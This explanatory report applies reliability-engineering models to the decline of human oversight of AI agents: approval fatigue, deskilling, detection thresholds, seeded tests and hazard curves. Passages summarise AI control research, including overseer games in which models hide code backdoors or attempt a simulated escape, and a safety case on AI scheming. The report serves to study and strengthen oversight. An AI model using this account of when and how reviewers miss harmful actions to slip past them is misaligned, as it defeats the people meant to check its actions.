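# Degradation and Remaining Useful Life Models for Weakening Human Oversight of AI

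## Human oversight of AI and the engineering of wear

Human oversight of AI is the work people do when they monitor, check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Reliability engineering is the study of how long things keep working and how they fail. To manage wear, engineers track the condition of a part such as a bearing or a battery, estimate how long it will last, and schedule inspections accordingly. People who review what AI systems do also get worse at it in some settings, over hours or months, which raises the question of whether the engineers' methods would work for human reviewers.

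Some software developers work all day with a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on the developer's computer. The AI company Anthropic sells one called Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its older default setting, in which the agent stops before it runs a command or changes a file, and the developer clicks to approve or refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this means "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, and that users approve 97% of the prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them.

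The shaft of a factory pump turns on a bearing, a steel ring packed with balls. Once a week a technician holds a sensor against the housing and records how strongly it vibrates. For a year or two the readings hardly change. Then small pits form in the steel, each ball knocks as it rolls over them, and the readings start to climb. The technician orders a new bearing and schedules the replacement for weeks before the old one would have seized.

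The developer's employer usually keeps no such log. The employer can count the commands the developer approved, but can't tell whether the developer read the last fifty as carefully as the first fifty.

### What counts as oversight

A group of researchers met in 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Their paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. Because the activity must be deliberate, an organisation has to give someone the role and train them for it, so a colleague who happens to spot an error doesn't count. The group judges effectiveness by how much less likely and less severe the harms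 become.

The same framework splits oversight into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when the developer refuses a command or a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and leads to changes in the AI system or in the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A tired or out-of-practice approver weakens real-time oversight, but detecting this is part of systemic oversight, as keeping a version of the technician's log for human reviewers would be.

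Several things have to hold before a reviewer can stop a bad action. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four:

- causal power, meaning that the reviewer can actually change what happens;
- epistemic access, meaning that the reviewer knows enough about the situation and the remedy;
- self-control, which includes keeping attention on the task;
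- fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk.

Their example of lost self-control is someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

These conditions help to separate wear from bad design. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A reviewer who sees that prompt lacks epistemic access from the start, so neither rest nor a forecast will help. An engineer would call this a defect in the part as delivered. Methods for wear apply when oversight worked at first and then got worse.

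As oversight weakened, the *detection probability*, the chance that a reviewer stops a harmful action that reaches them, would fall. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble in a stream of activity and can either miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. A developer who refused every command would have a detection probability of 100% but would get no work done, so the figure means little without the rate of needless refusals.

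An approval log doesn't show the detection probability, because harmful actions are rare and a missed one looks like any other approval. One way to estimate it is a *seeded test*, in which someone places a known bad item, made harmless, in a reviewer's normal work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call such items canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining.

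Anthropic's August article reports a large test of this kind, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers caught it 143 times, or 13.6%. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment where their own projects were not at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default, so 13.6% may well underestimate how often a developer guarding a live database would catch such a command. The figure is also a group average. Each tester saw only one planted command, which is far too little to estimate any one person's catch rate.

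### What the technician knows about the bearing

*Degradation* is a gradual change in condition that brings a system closer to failure. In the bearing, the steel becomes pitted. The technician can't see the pits without taking the pump apart, so he or she measures vibration instead. Engineers call this *condition monitoring*, the repeated measurement of a working system to find decline before failure. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) counts monitoring with sensors among the important advances of recent decades.

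Engineers treat a bearing as failed once its performance falls below a level they choose, called the *failure threshold*. They tend to set it well short of seizure, because a seized bearing can also wreck the shaft. For vibration, where higher is worse, the threshold is an upper limit. *Remaining useful life* is the time left until the bearing first crosses the threshold, given what the engineer knows now.

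Suppose the plant's limit is 7 millimetres per second, this week's reading is 5, and the readings have lately risen by 0.2 a week. If that trend holds, the bearing has ten weeks left. If next week's reading is 5.6, the estimate drops to seven weeks at the old rate of rise, or to little more than two if the faster rise continues. Because each new reading can change the forecast, a good engineer gives a margin of error with it.

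A ruined bearing in a running pump is easy to notice because it gets loud and hot. But in a standby pump, which runs only when the main pump stops, a bearing can rust solid without anyone knowing. This is a *hidden failure*, one that nobody notices until they need the failed function. Plants check for it by starting the standby pump on a schedule. The time between planned tests is the *inspection interval*.

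Human review of AI is more like a standby pump than a running one, because its deterioration can go unnoticed until it is needed. When the agent proposes nothing harmful, an attentive developer and one who clicks without reading produce the same approvals and working software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation", a condition in which agents act faster than people can review. It can persist unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

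Anthropic's change of default moves the developer further in that direction. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise. Claude Code falls back to manual approval when the automated check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The developer then has to take over when something looks wrong, after having had less practice recently at deciding which actions to approve.

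### Hours, months and years

Attention fades within a session. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for people who stop paying close attention to what they approve, and in its experiment the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Gaube and colleagues write that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. A break or a night's sleep presumably restores much of the lost attention.

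Skill fades more slowly, over months. A developer who lets the agent write most of the code gets less practice at reading and writing it, and needs that practice to judge a command. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that maintained it. Mitchell and colleagues trace the worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 paper on the ironies of automation that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". A few days of rest won't restore a lost skill, but regular work without the AI might.

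Experience can also change how people supervise without making them worse at it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who counted only refused approval prompts could easily mistake this change for weaker oversight.

Rules and staffing shift over years. An organisation starts to expect more output, which leaves its reviewers less time for each item. Experienced people leave, and their replacements never learned to do the work by hand. A manager widens the list of actions that need no approval. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. These changes can all happen without any reviewer becoming less alert or less skilled, and some of them happen abruptly, as when Anthropic's new default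 took effect on a set date.

A test that suits one of these timescales can miss the others. Seeded tests every Monday at nine would detect a year's loss of skill but miss any decline later in the week. A single day-long experiment would detect short-term decline but miss the yearly loss. The declines may also feed one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sketches a path from decision fatigue to disengagement and eventually to lost skills and knowledge. If that is right, short-term fatigue has lasting effects, much as repeated load does on steel. Confirming this would require following the same reviewers for months.

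### Reliability engineering comes to AI

Engineers and statisticians have proposed reliability methods for AI for several years, mostly treating the machine as the thing that fails. They start from a standard definition of reliability, which *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) repeats, as the ability to perform required functions under stated conditions for a specified period. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) identifies failure, time and environment as the definition's three elements, and notes that cycles of use may be a better measure of time for AI than calendar time. The same could hold for reviewers, since the number of prompts they have answered may predict a missed command better than their hours at the desk.

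In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to include people in a reliability model of AI. They divide an AI system into data, model, computing infrastructure, software and human parts, and approximate its reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of the parts. They also use the bathtub curve, in which failure rates start high, settle and rise again. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a blog post on the OECD's AI site, illustrates the curve with a car that has faults when new, runs steadily for years and then wears out. Mishra and colleagues put the degradation of human skills in the wear-out phase.

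Their multiplication assumes that the parts fail independently, which they say may need more thought for tightly integrated systems. The assumption looks wrong for oversight. When a model rarely errs, its reviewer has little to catch and may become less attentive as a result. Their data also don't cover reviewers. They counted 91 failures on OpenAI's public status page between May and October 2024 and filed four under "human", all on the support platform.

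More recently, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argued in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the established methods still apply to AI, but that stress, repair and exposure need new meanings. A repair may be a retrained model, and exposure may be a count of tool calls. They also propose that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its reference data or its tools change. This rule would make it harder to measure reviewers, because a reviewer's detection probability for one version of an agent may not hold for the next, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

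Human reliability analysis, an older field with roots in aviation and nuclear power, treats people as the part that fails. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) finds that the field has too little data and no rigorous quantitative link between measures of human performance and reliability outcomes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) comes closer to a wear curve for reviewers. For its simulation, it assumes a curve taken from psychology, in which performance rises during a warm-up and then falls as workload accumulates. No published work appears to have fitted a remaining-life model to real people who oversee AI.

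Such a model would let an organisation forecast when its reviewers' detection probability will fall too low. It could also provide a warning based on a *precursor signal* (a measurable change that tends to come before failure) and a schedule for seeded tests. Even with an automated check that catches 89% of dangerous commands, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves rather than rely on the check alone, because a miss there would do the most harm.

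The engineering method could work for some uses in human oversight and fail for others, especially since a reviewer, unlike a bearing, recovers, learns and may notice the test. A forecast requires an agreed threshold and a decline steady enough to project forward. A warning requires a signal that changes before the detection probability does. A test schedule requires only a way to plant bad items and a rough estimate of how fast reviewers' performance declines.

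## When oversight counts as failed

A plant can set a vibration limit of 7 millimetres per second because engineers know roughly what that reading means for the steel. Human oversight has no agreed limit, or even an agreed quantity to measure. An organisation could track the harm that gets past its reviewers, the time they spend on each item, their detection probability, or how often they reject harmless items.

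### Choosing what to measure

The measure of failure closest to the purpose of oversight is the harm it lets through. Anthropic measured something similar in May and June 2026, using Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage to production, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Sessions weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work people did in each.

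This measure comes too late to serve as a warning, because the harm has already happened. It is also noisy when harm is rare. If an average of two harmful actions get through each month, then by chance alone about one month in seven will have none and about one in twenty will have five or more.

Review time is much easier to collect because most software already logs it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search for a hidden error. The chance of finding the error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error when one exists. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten.

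A drop in review time can look like a drop in detection, but a sensible reviewer also checks less when the AI makes fewer mistakes. In Lijo's worked example, a missed error takes ten hours to undo and a found one takes ten minutes. Under those assumptions, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to under one as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in both cases. If a reviewer wrongly believes the AI has improved that much and cuts checking time by the same amount, about 8.5% of drafts go out with an error.

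Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs of nine figures each. When its instructions understated the drafting model's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment involved no people, but a manager would also have difficulty telling from a time log whether a reviewer's trust was justified, because justified and unjustified trust both shorten the review.

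Detection probability avoids this problem, and seeded tests can estimate it directly. But it can fall for two different reasons, and telling them apart requires data on false alarms.

### Telling bad from good, and being ready to object

Signal detection theory describes yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who oversee AI.

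We can treat each command an agent proposes as raising some level of suspicion in the developer. Harmful commands raise more suspicion on average, but a harmless command that deletes a temporary folder can look worse than a harmful one with a routine name. *Sensitivity* measures how well the developer tells harmful commands from harmless ones. It is the distance between the two groups' average suspicion levels, in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the level of suspicion at which the developer refuses a command, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A developer with a higher criterion is less ready to object.

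*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people checking AI-assisted work:

- sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the detection probability, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer refuses. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(84%) is about 1 and z(50%) is 0.

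In an example with invented numbers, a developer with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0 catches 84% of harmful commands and needlessly refuses 16% of harmless ones. If the criterion rises to 1, the developer catches 50% and needlessly refuses about 2%. The developer can still tell the commands apart as well as before, but is less willing to object. If instead the criterion stays at 0 and sensitivity falls to 1, the developer catches 69% and needlessly refuses 31%.

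Detection probability falls both when people adopt a stricter criterion and when they lose ability, and only the false-alarm rate can distinguish the two. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) warn in *Beyond detection rate* that even this comparison fails for people who rarely raise false alarms to begin with, because their rate has no room to fall. Anthropic's 13.6% catch rate comes without the testers' rate of needless refusals, so it can't show whether they failed to recognise the danger or were unwilling to stop. Overall accuracy scores have the same weakness, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for people who use AI advice and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues for AI models that audit recommendations.

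In a small test, a reviewer may catch all five planted items, and z is infinite for a hit rate of 100%. The usual correction adds half an item to the hits and one to the total, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. Running several rounds of testing is better than relying on the correction.

In laboratory studies of long watches, people consistently become more reluctant to object. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of this research and find much less agreement about whether people also lose sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals. They describe a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions that found an average loss of sensitivity, and later arguments that very low false-alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric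 curve changes in a vigilance task*, compared 129 people's performance in the first and last four minutes of a watch. They found decisive evidence of more lapses of attention, strong evidence of a stricter criterion and only weak evidence of lost sensitivity. By contrast, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports a large fall in sensitivity over 18 minutes, and a smaller one among people who received regular feedback.

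The answer affects what a manager should do. Clearer instructions, or an end to complaints about needless refusals, might shift a criterion within a day. Lost sensitivity probably requires rest, practice or better information about each command.

### From tolerated harm to a threshold

An organisation can set the threshold by working backwards from the harm it is willing to accept:

missed harms = N × p × (1 − d)

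Here N is the number of actions that reach the reviewer in some period, p is the share that are harmful, and d is the detection probability. With 10,000 actions a month, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, ten harmful actions arrive. A reviewer with a detection probability of 0.8 stops eight of them, and two get through. If the organisation tolerates at most M missed harms, the formula rearranges to:

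lowest acceptable d = 1 − M / (N × p)

The illustration below holds M at two a month.

| Actions a month | Harmful share | Harmful actions | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 0 |

Other industries already set numerical limits on harm. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites US limits of one in 100,000 per flight hour for aircraft fatalities and one in 10,000 per year for damage to a nuclear reactor's core. For AI agents, someone would have to choose M, probably separately for each level of severity, because the formula counts a lost scratch file and a leaked customer database as one harm each.

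When the number of actions doubles to 20,000 a month, a reviewer who still catches 80% of the harmful ones lets four through. Oversight has failed, even though the reviewer has not declined. The reviewer could try to catch 90% by objecting more readily, but would then refuse more harmless actions. With a sensitivity of 2, a reviewer refuses about 1,200 harmless actions a month when catching 80% at the old volume, and about 4,700 when catching 90% at the new volume. An organisation therefore also needs a limit on false alarms.

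A safer AI lowers the threshold. If the harmful share halves, a detection probability of 0.6 is enough, and if the share falls to 1 in 5,000, the organisation would meet its limit with no review. But reviewers can also become worse at detecting harm as it becomes rarer. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which people search images for a target such as a weapon in a bag. Making targets rare raised the share of targets people missed from 10% to as much as 30 or 40%, mainly because they required more evidence before reporting one. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern in people who label data for AI systems.

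Suppose the number of harmful actions falls from ten to five a month while the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%. Missed harms then rise from 1 to 1.5 a month, even though the AI has become safer. Halving the number of harmful actions would probably raise the miss rate by less than that, since these experiments usually compare rare targets with ones that appear half the time. The effect also seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who never learned whether they were right showed little or no such shift. Many people who approve an agent's commands get hardly any feedback, so it isn't clear how strongly the finding applies to them.

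Objecting less can also be the right response. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best criterion depends on how rare errors are and how harmful misses and false alarms are. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2, and catching a harmful action is worth 100 times as much as avoiding a needless refusal. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the best criterion gives a detection probability of only 44%. At 1 in 10,000 it gives about 10%, but missed harms per 10,000 actions fall from 5.6 to 0.9. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a model of advice-taking, in which people do better by accepting more of the AI's advice when the AI is more accurate than they are. Under a fixed minimum for detection probability, both cases would count as failures. The organisation has to recalculate the minimum whenever the volume of actions or the share that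 is harmful changes.

### Worn or outgrown

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" for AI systems that carry out AI research as the oversight needed minus the oversight achieved. The need rises if these systems produce more work to review, make more errors or take part in higher-stakes decisions, and falls if they become less error-prone than people. The oversight achieved can also fall, for instance when researchers lose their hands-on knowledge of the code.

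Degradation is a decline in the reviewers. Reviewers who are as good as ever can also be outgrown, when the detection probability required of them rises above the one they achieve. Both shorten the remaining useful life. For example, the reviewers' detection probability might stay at 0.85 while the number of actions grows by 5% a month from 10,000. With the same limit of two missed harms, the required probability starts at 0.80 and passes 0.85 after about six months. If the reviewers' detection probability also drops by 0.01 a month, it falls below the required level in less than three months. A forecast based only on the reviewers' record would miss the growth in the number of actions.

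An AI can also outgrow its reviewer, because a more capable AI may make mistakes that are harder to see. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. A version of GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. The article treats this change and the loss of practice as a single erosion of competence. But a physicist who has kept up every skill since 2023 could still find the latest model's errors harder to spot, and more practice might do little to help, though it would help someone who had lost skill.

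Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. They then fitted curves that relate success in each game to the models' general ability. They measured ability in Elo points, the rating system from chess, in which a player 400 points behind expects to win about 9% of the time. For a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability, the estimated success rates for oversight were:

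- 51.7% in Debate, where a judge decides between two arguing models;
- 13.5% in Mafia, a game of hidden roles;
- 10.0% in Backdoor Code, where the Guard looks for sabotage in a program;
- 9.4% in Wargames, a simulated escape from an AI company.

A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so the Debate figure is less impressive than it looks. The estimates assume that each overseen model goes on to oversee a stronger one, with the number of steps that gives oversight the best chance of success.

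Success rates fell as the gap widened, but how they fell differed between games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the saboteur more than the inspector, though mostly because stronger models wrote more working backdoors rather than better-hidden ones. An organisation therefore can't apply a single rate of decline from these games to all its reviewers.

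The study also differs from human oversight because its overseers were AI models and its Houdinis had instructions to win, whereas most errors that reach a human reviewer are probably accidents. Still, its method suggests how one might forecast the success of a person whose ability stays fixed. In a hypothetical case where a reviewer starts level with the AI at a task and the AI gains 100 points a year, the reviewer's chance of success would fall from 50% to 36% after one year, 24% after two and 9% after four.

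Two sets of seeded tests could help show whether a reviewer has degraded or the AI has outgrown the reviewer. One set would stay equally difficult each year, with fresh items so that reviewers don't remember the answers. The other would use mistakes typical of the current AI. A falling score on the constant set points to degradation. If that score holds steady while the score on current mistakes falls, the AI has outgrown the reviewer. Chan and colleagues suggest a useful companion measure, the share of AI-produced work later found to have defects, broken down by how much oversight it received.

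### Reviewers who were never good enough

Suppose oversight counts as failed when a reviewer catches less than 80% of harmful actions, and a new reviewer catches 60% in the first week and still catches 60% a year later. Oversight has failed the whole time without degrading. Its remaining useful life was zero on the first day, so there is nothing to forecast.

Sometimes the task makes such a failure unavoidable. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) examines AI-drafted legal documents and distinguishes mistakes in a draft from omissions. A lawyer can catch a fabricated citation by looking it up, but can find an omitted controlling precedent only by redoing the research. If three in ten serious errors were omissions, a lawyer who checked only the draft would have a detection probability of at most 0.7, however alert and experienced. Gaube and colleagues accept that in some settings oversight may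 not be humanly possible.

Other cases are easier to fix. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine AI models as safety monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. On average, they fell 39 points short of the best possible score. The shortfall had no detectable link to model capability, but a sample of nine could reveal only a strong one. When the instructions specified what to compare, the models scored almost 100%. Human reviewers may also do badly from the start because nobody has told them what to look for, and a better checklist might be enough to fix that.

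A reviewer can also start below the threshold and then get worse. Anthropic's testers started at about 17%, so by a threshold of 0.8 their oversight had already failed before it degraded.

Organisations often don't know how well their reviewers performed at first. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that certain AI models could not cause severe harm through deception. The argument assumes that AI systems used inside the company will face oversight at least as effective as that applied to human employees. The external reviewers object that this baseline is "asserted, not demonstrated". Without a measured baseline, an organisation that finds a detection probability of 0.6 next year can't tell whether it has fallen from 0.9 or was always 0.6. To measure the baseline, the organisation has to run seeded tests and count false alarms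 in the reviewers' first weeks, and record which version of the AI they were checking.

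## Does oversight age? Failure rates over time

A failure threshold lets an organisation say when a reviewer's oversight has failed. To decide when to rest, rotate or retest reviewers, the organisation also needs to know whether failure becomes more likely the longer they have been at work. Engineers studied this question for aircraft parts and found that most parts don't become more likely to fail as they age.

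### The hazard rate

Suppose 100 reviewers start work on the same day, all above the threshold. The *reliability function*, R(t), is the share whose oversight has not yet failed at time t. The *hazard rate*, h(t), is the rate of failure at time t among those who have not yet failed. If 80 reviewers are still above the threshold on 1 June and 4 of them fall below it that month, June's hazard is 4 in 80, or 5%, even though only 4% of the original group failed that month. The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard added up from the start to time t, and R(t) = e^(−H(t)).

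Failure can also mean a reviewer's first missed harmful action. The monthly hazard is then the number of harmful actions per month times (1 − d), where d is the detection probability. With ten harmful actions a month, the hazard rises from 2 to 3 a month when the detection probability falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The hazard therefore rises as a reviewer wears out, provided that harmful actions keep arriving at the same rate.

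Engineers often describe the hazard with the *Weibull distribution*, which has a scale s and a shape k:

- R(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)
- h(t) = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1)

The scale is the time by which 63% of units have failed, whatever the shape. The shape determines how the hazard changes with age. The hazard rises when the shape is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out. It is constant when the shape is exactly 1 and falls when the shape is below 1. The illustration below sets the scale at 12 months.

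| Shape | Failed by month 3 | Failed by month 12 | When age doubles, the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 32% | 63% | falls by 19% |
| 1 | 22% | 63% | stays the same |
| 3 | 2% | 63% | quadruples |

### What a half-life would assume

Saying that oversight has a half-life, such as six months, assumes a shape of exactly 1. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) explains that a half-life is the median remaining life from any starting time, which is possible only if the hazard is constant. With a half-life of six months, half the reviewers would still be above the threshold after six months and a quarter after a year. A reviewer who had stayed above it for five years would have the same outlook as one who started yesterday. A half-life is therefore a poor argument for rotating reviewers, because a new reviewer would be no safer than the one who left.

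Ord applied the idea to AI agents, using data from the research organisation METR on how often agents complete software tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. A constant hazard per minute of human working time fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

A constant hazard fit people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts that they would complete about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Their hazard seemed to fall as tasks got longer. However, these people were doing tasks rather than checking someone else's work.

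### Fifty-one people watching lights

Two US Air Force researchers, Askren and Regulinski (1969), asked in *Quantifying Human Performance for Reliability Analysis of Systems* whether the statistics of equipment failure could describe human error. They had 51 students and Air Force personnel watch a circle of twenty lights for 30 minutes. The lights flashed in turn, about one a second, and participants had to press a hand-held switch when a light failed to flash, which happened at random moments. After each participant had practiced for two minutes, the researchers recorded how long that person took to make a first miss and a first false alarm.

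The first misses came from 2 seconds to 27 minutes into the watch. Askren and Regulinski tested five standard distributions against these times. They rejected the normal and the exponential, which has a constant hazard, but the Weibull, gamma and log-normal fitted acceptably. For the first error of either kind, the Weibull had a shape of about 0.7 and a scale of 268 seconds, so it predicts that 70% of people get through the first minute without an error.

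A shape parameter of 0.7 means that the hazard falls over time, the opposite of wear-out. On the fitted curve, it drops from about 0.25 errors a minute at the first minute to 0.12 at the tenth. Someone who has gone ten minutes without an error has an 89% chance of getting through the eleventh, while someone just starting has a 70% chance of getting through the first.

At a 1970 workshop (U.S. Navy, 1971), Regulinski proposed using the mean time to error, together with the cost of each kind of error, to decide when to replace a person. In the lights experiment, the mean was a little over five minutes. But replacing everyone who had lasted that long would bring in newcomers with a higher hazard.

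The experiment gives weak evidence about what happens later in a watch. According to the fitted curve, only about five of the 51 people would have reached fifteen minutes without an error, which is around when laboratory studies often find that attention starts to fail. Regulinski also told the workshop that such experiments should be short, with a simple task or well-trained people, to limit errors from learning and fatigue. Results from an experiment designed this way can't show that people don't tire.

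Arthur Siegel, a psychologist at the same workshop, also objected that one could change the distribution by changing how confident the observers had to be. In signal detection terms, a watcher with a stricter criterion would make a first false alarm later and a first miss sooner. The shape of 0.7 may therefore depend partly on the instructions.

Some writers assume that people wear out. In *Mathematical Characterization of Human Reliability for Multi-Task System Operations*, Giuntini models human error as a bathtub curve with phases of learning, stable work and fatigue. He gives the fatigue phase a Weibull shape parameter that is "usually 3 or more", but offers no data for this figure.

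### When the careless drop out first

A falling hazard may mean that people improve as they go, perhaps because they warm up, but it can also appear when nobody changes. Suppose half of a group of reviewers are careful and make errors at a constant rate of 0.02 a minute, while the other half are careless and make them at a constant rate of 0.2 a minute. The illustration follows 100 such reviewers until each makes a first error.

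| Minute | Careful people still without an error | Careless people still without an error | Hazard for the whole group, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 45 | 18 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 41 | 7 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 34 | 1 | 0.025 |

The group's hazard falls by more than half in ten minutes because the careless people make their first errors early and are then no longer counted, which leaves mostly careful people.

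The same effect can hide real decline in individual reviewers. If everyone's error rate rises steadily by half over the ten minutes, from 0.02 to 0.03 for some reviewers and from 0.2 to 0.3 for the others, the group's hazard still falls from 0.11 to about 0.056. A manager who looked only at the group's hazard would conclude that reviewers improve with time on the job, even though they are all getting worse.

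Other analysts fitted Weibull curves to METR's results and found shapes below 1, about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI models. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that the agents' hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves fitted to a group of tasks can't support this conclusion. If tasks share one underlying hazard curve but differ in difficulty, the fitted shape is only a minimum for the true shape within a task. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53.

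By the same reasoning, if the watchers in the lights experiment shared one hazard curve and differed only in how error-prone they were, the 0.7 is a minimum, so each person's own hazard could have been falling, constant or rising.

Testing the same people twice can help separate these explanations. In the example above, 48% of the group gets through ten minutes without an error. Suppose everyone returns the next day for another ten minutes. If some people are consistently more careful than others, 34% will get through both sessions without an error. If everyone is alike and each person's hazard falls during a session, only 23% (48% of 48%) will. Zhao derives the general rule for AI agents, whose runs are easy to repeat. The rule assumes that one run doesn't affect the next, which is harder to guarantee with people because they remember the previous session.

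Comparing short sessions with long ones also assumes that the first ten minutes of an hour-long session are like a ten-minute session. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption for AI with chains of arithmetic. One model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Knowing that a shift will be long might also change how people behave from the first minute. An organisation can avoid this problem by keeping sessions the same length and placing seeded tests at several points within them.

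Seeded tests also keep careless people in the count if everyone continues to be tested after a miss. Losing careless people doesn't affect Anthropic's finding that catch rates fall with the number of prompts, because each tester faced only one planted command. That finding is therefore better evidence of decline within a session than the lights experiment is of improvement.

### Age limits for parts and for people

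Maintenance engineers long assumed that older parts fail more often, so they overhauled or replaced parts at fixed ages. Nowlan and Heap tested this assumption on airline equipment in a 1978 study. The building-engineering guide WBDG lists the six failure patterns they found, with the share of items that followed each at United Airlines and in two later studies.

| Chance of failure as the item ages | United Airlines | Swedish study | US Navy |
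|---|---|---|---|
| High, then level, then rising (the bathtub) | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Level, then rising | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| Rising steadily | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Low when new, then level | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Level throughout | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| High when new, then level | 68% | 66% | 29% |

At United, 89% of items followed one of the last three patterns, in which items don't wear out with age. Nowlan and Heap concluded that maintenance based only on age would do little or nothing to reduce the failure rate, whatever age the airline chose. Overhauls could even raise it, because a freshly overhauled item returns to the high failure rate of a new one.

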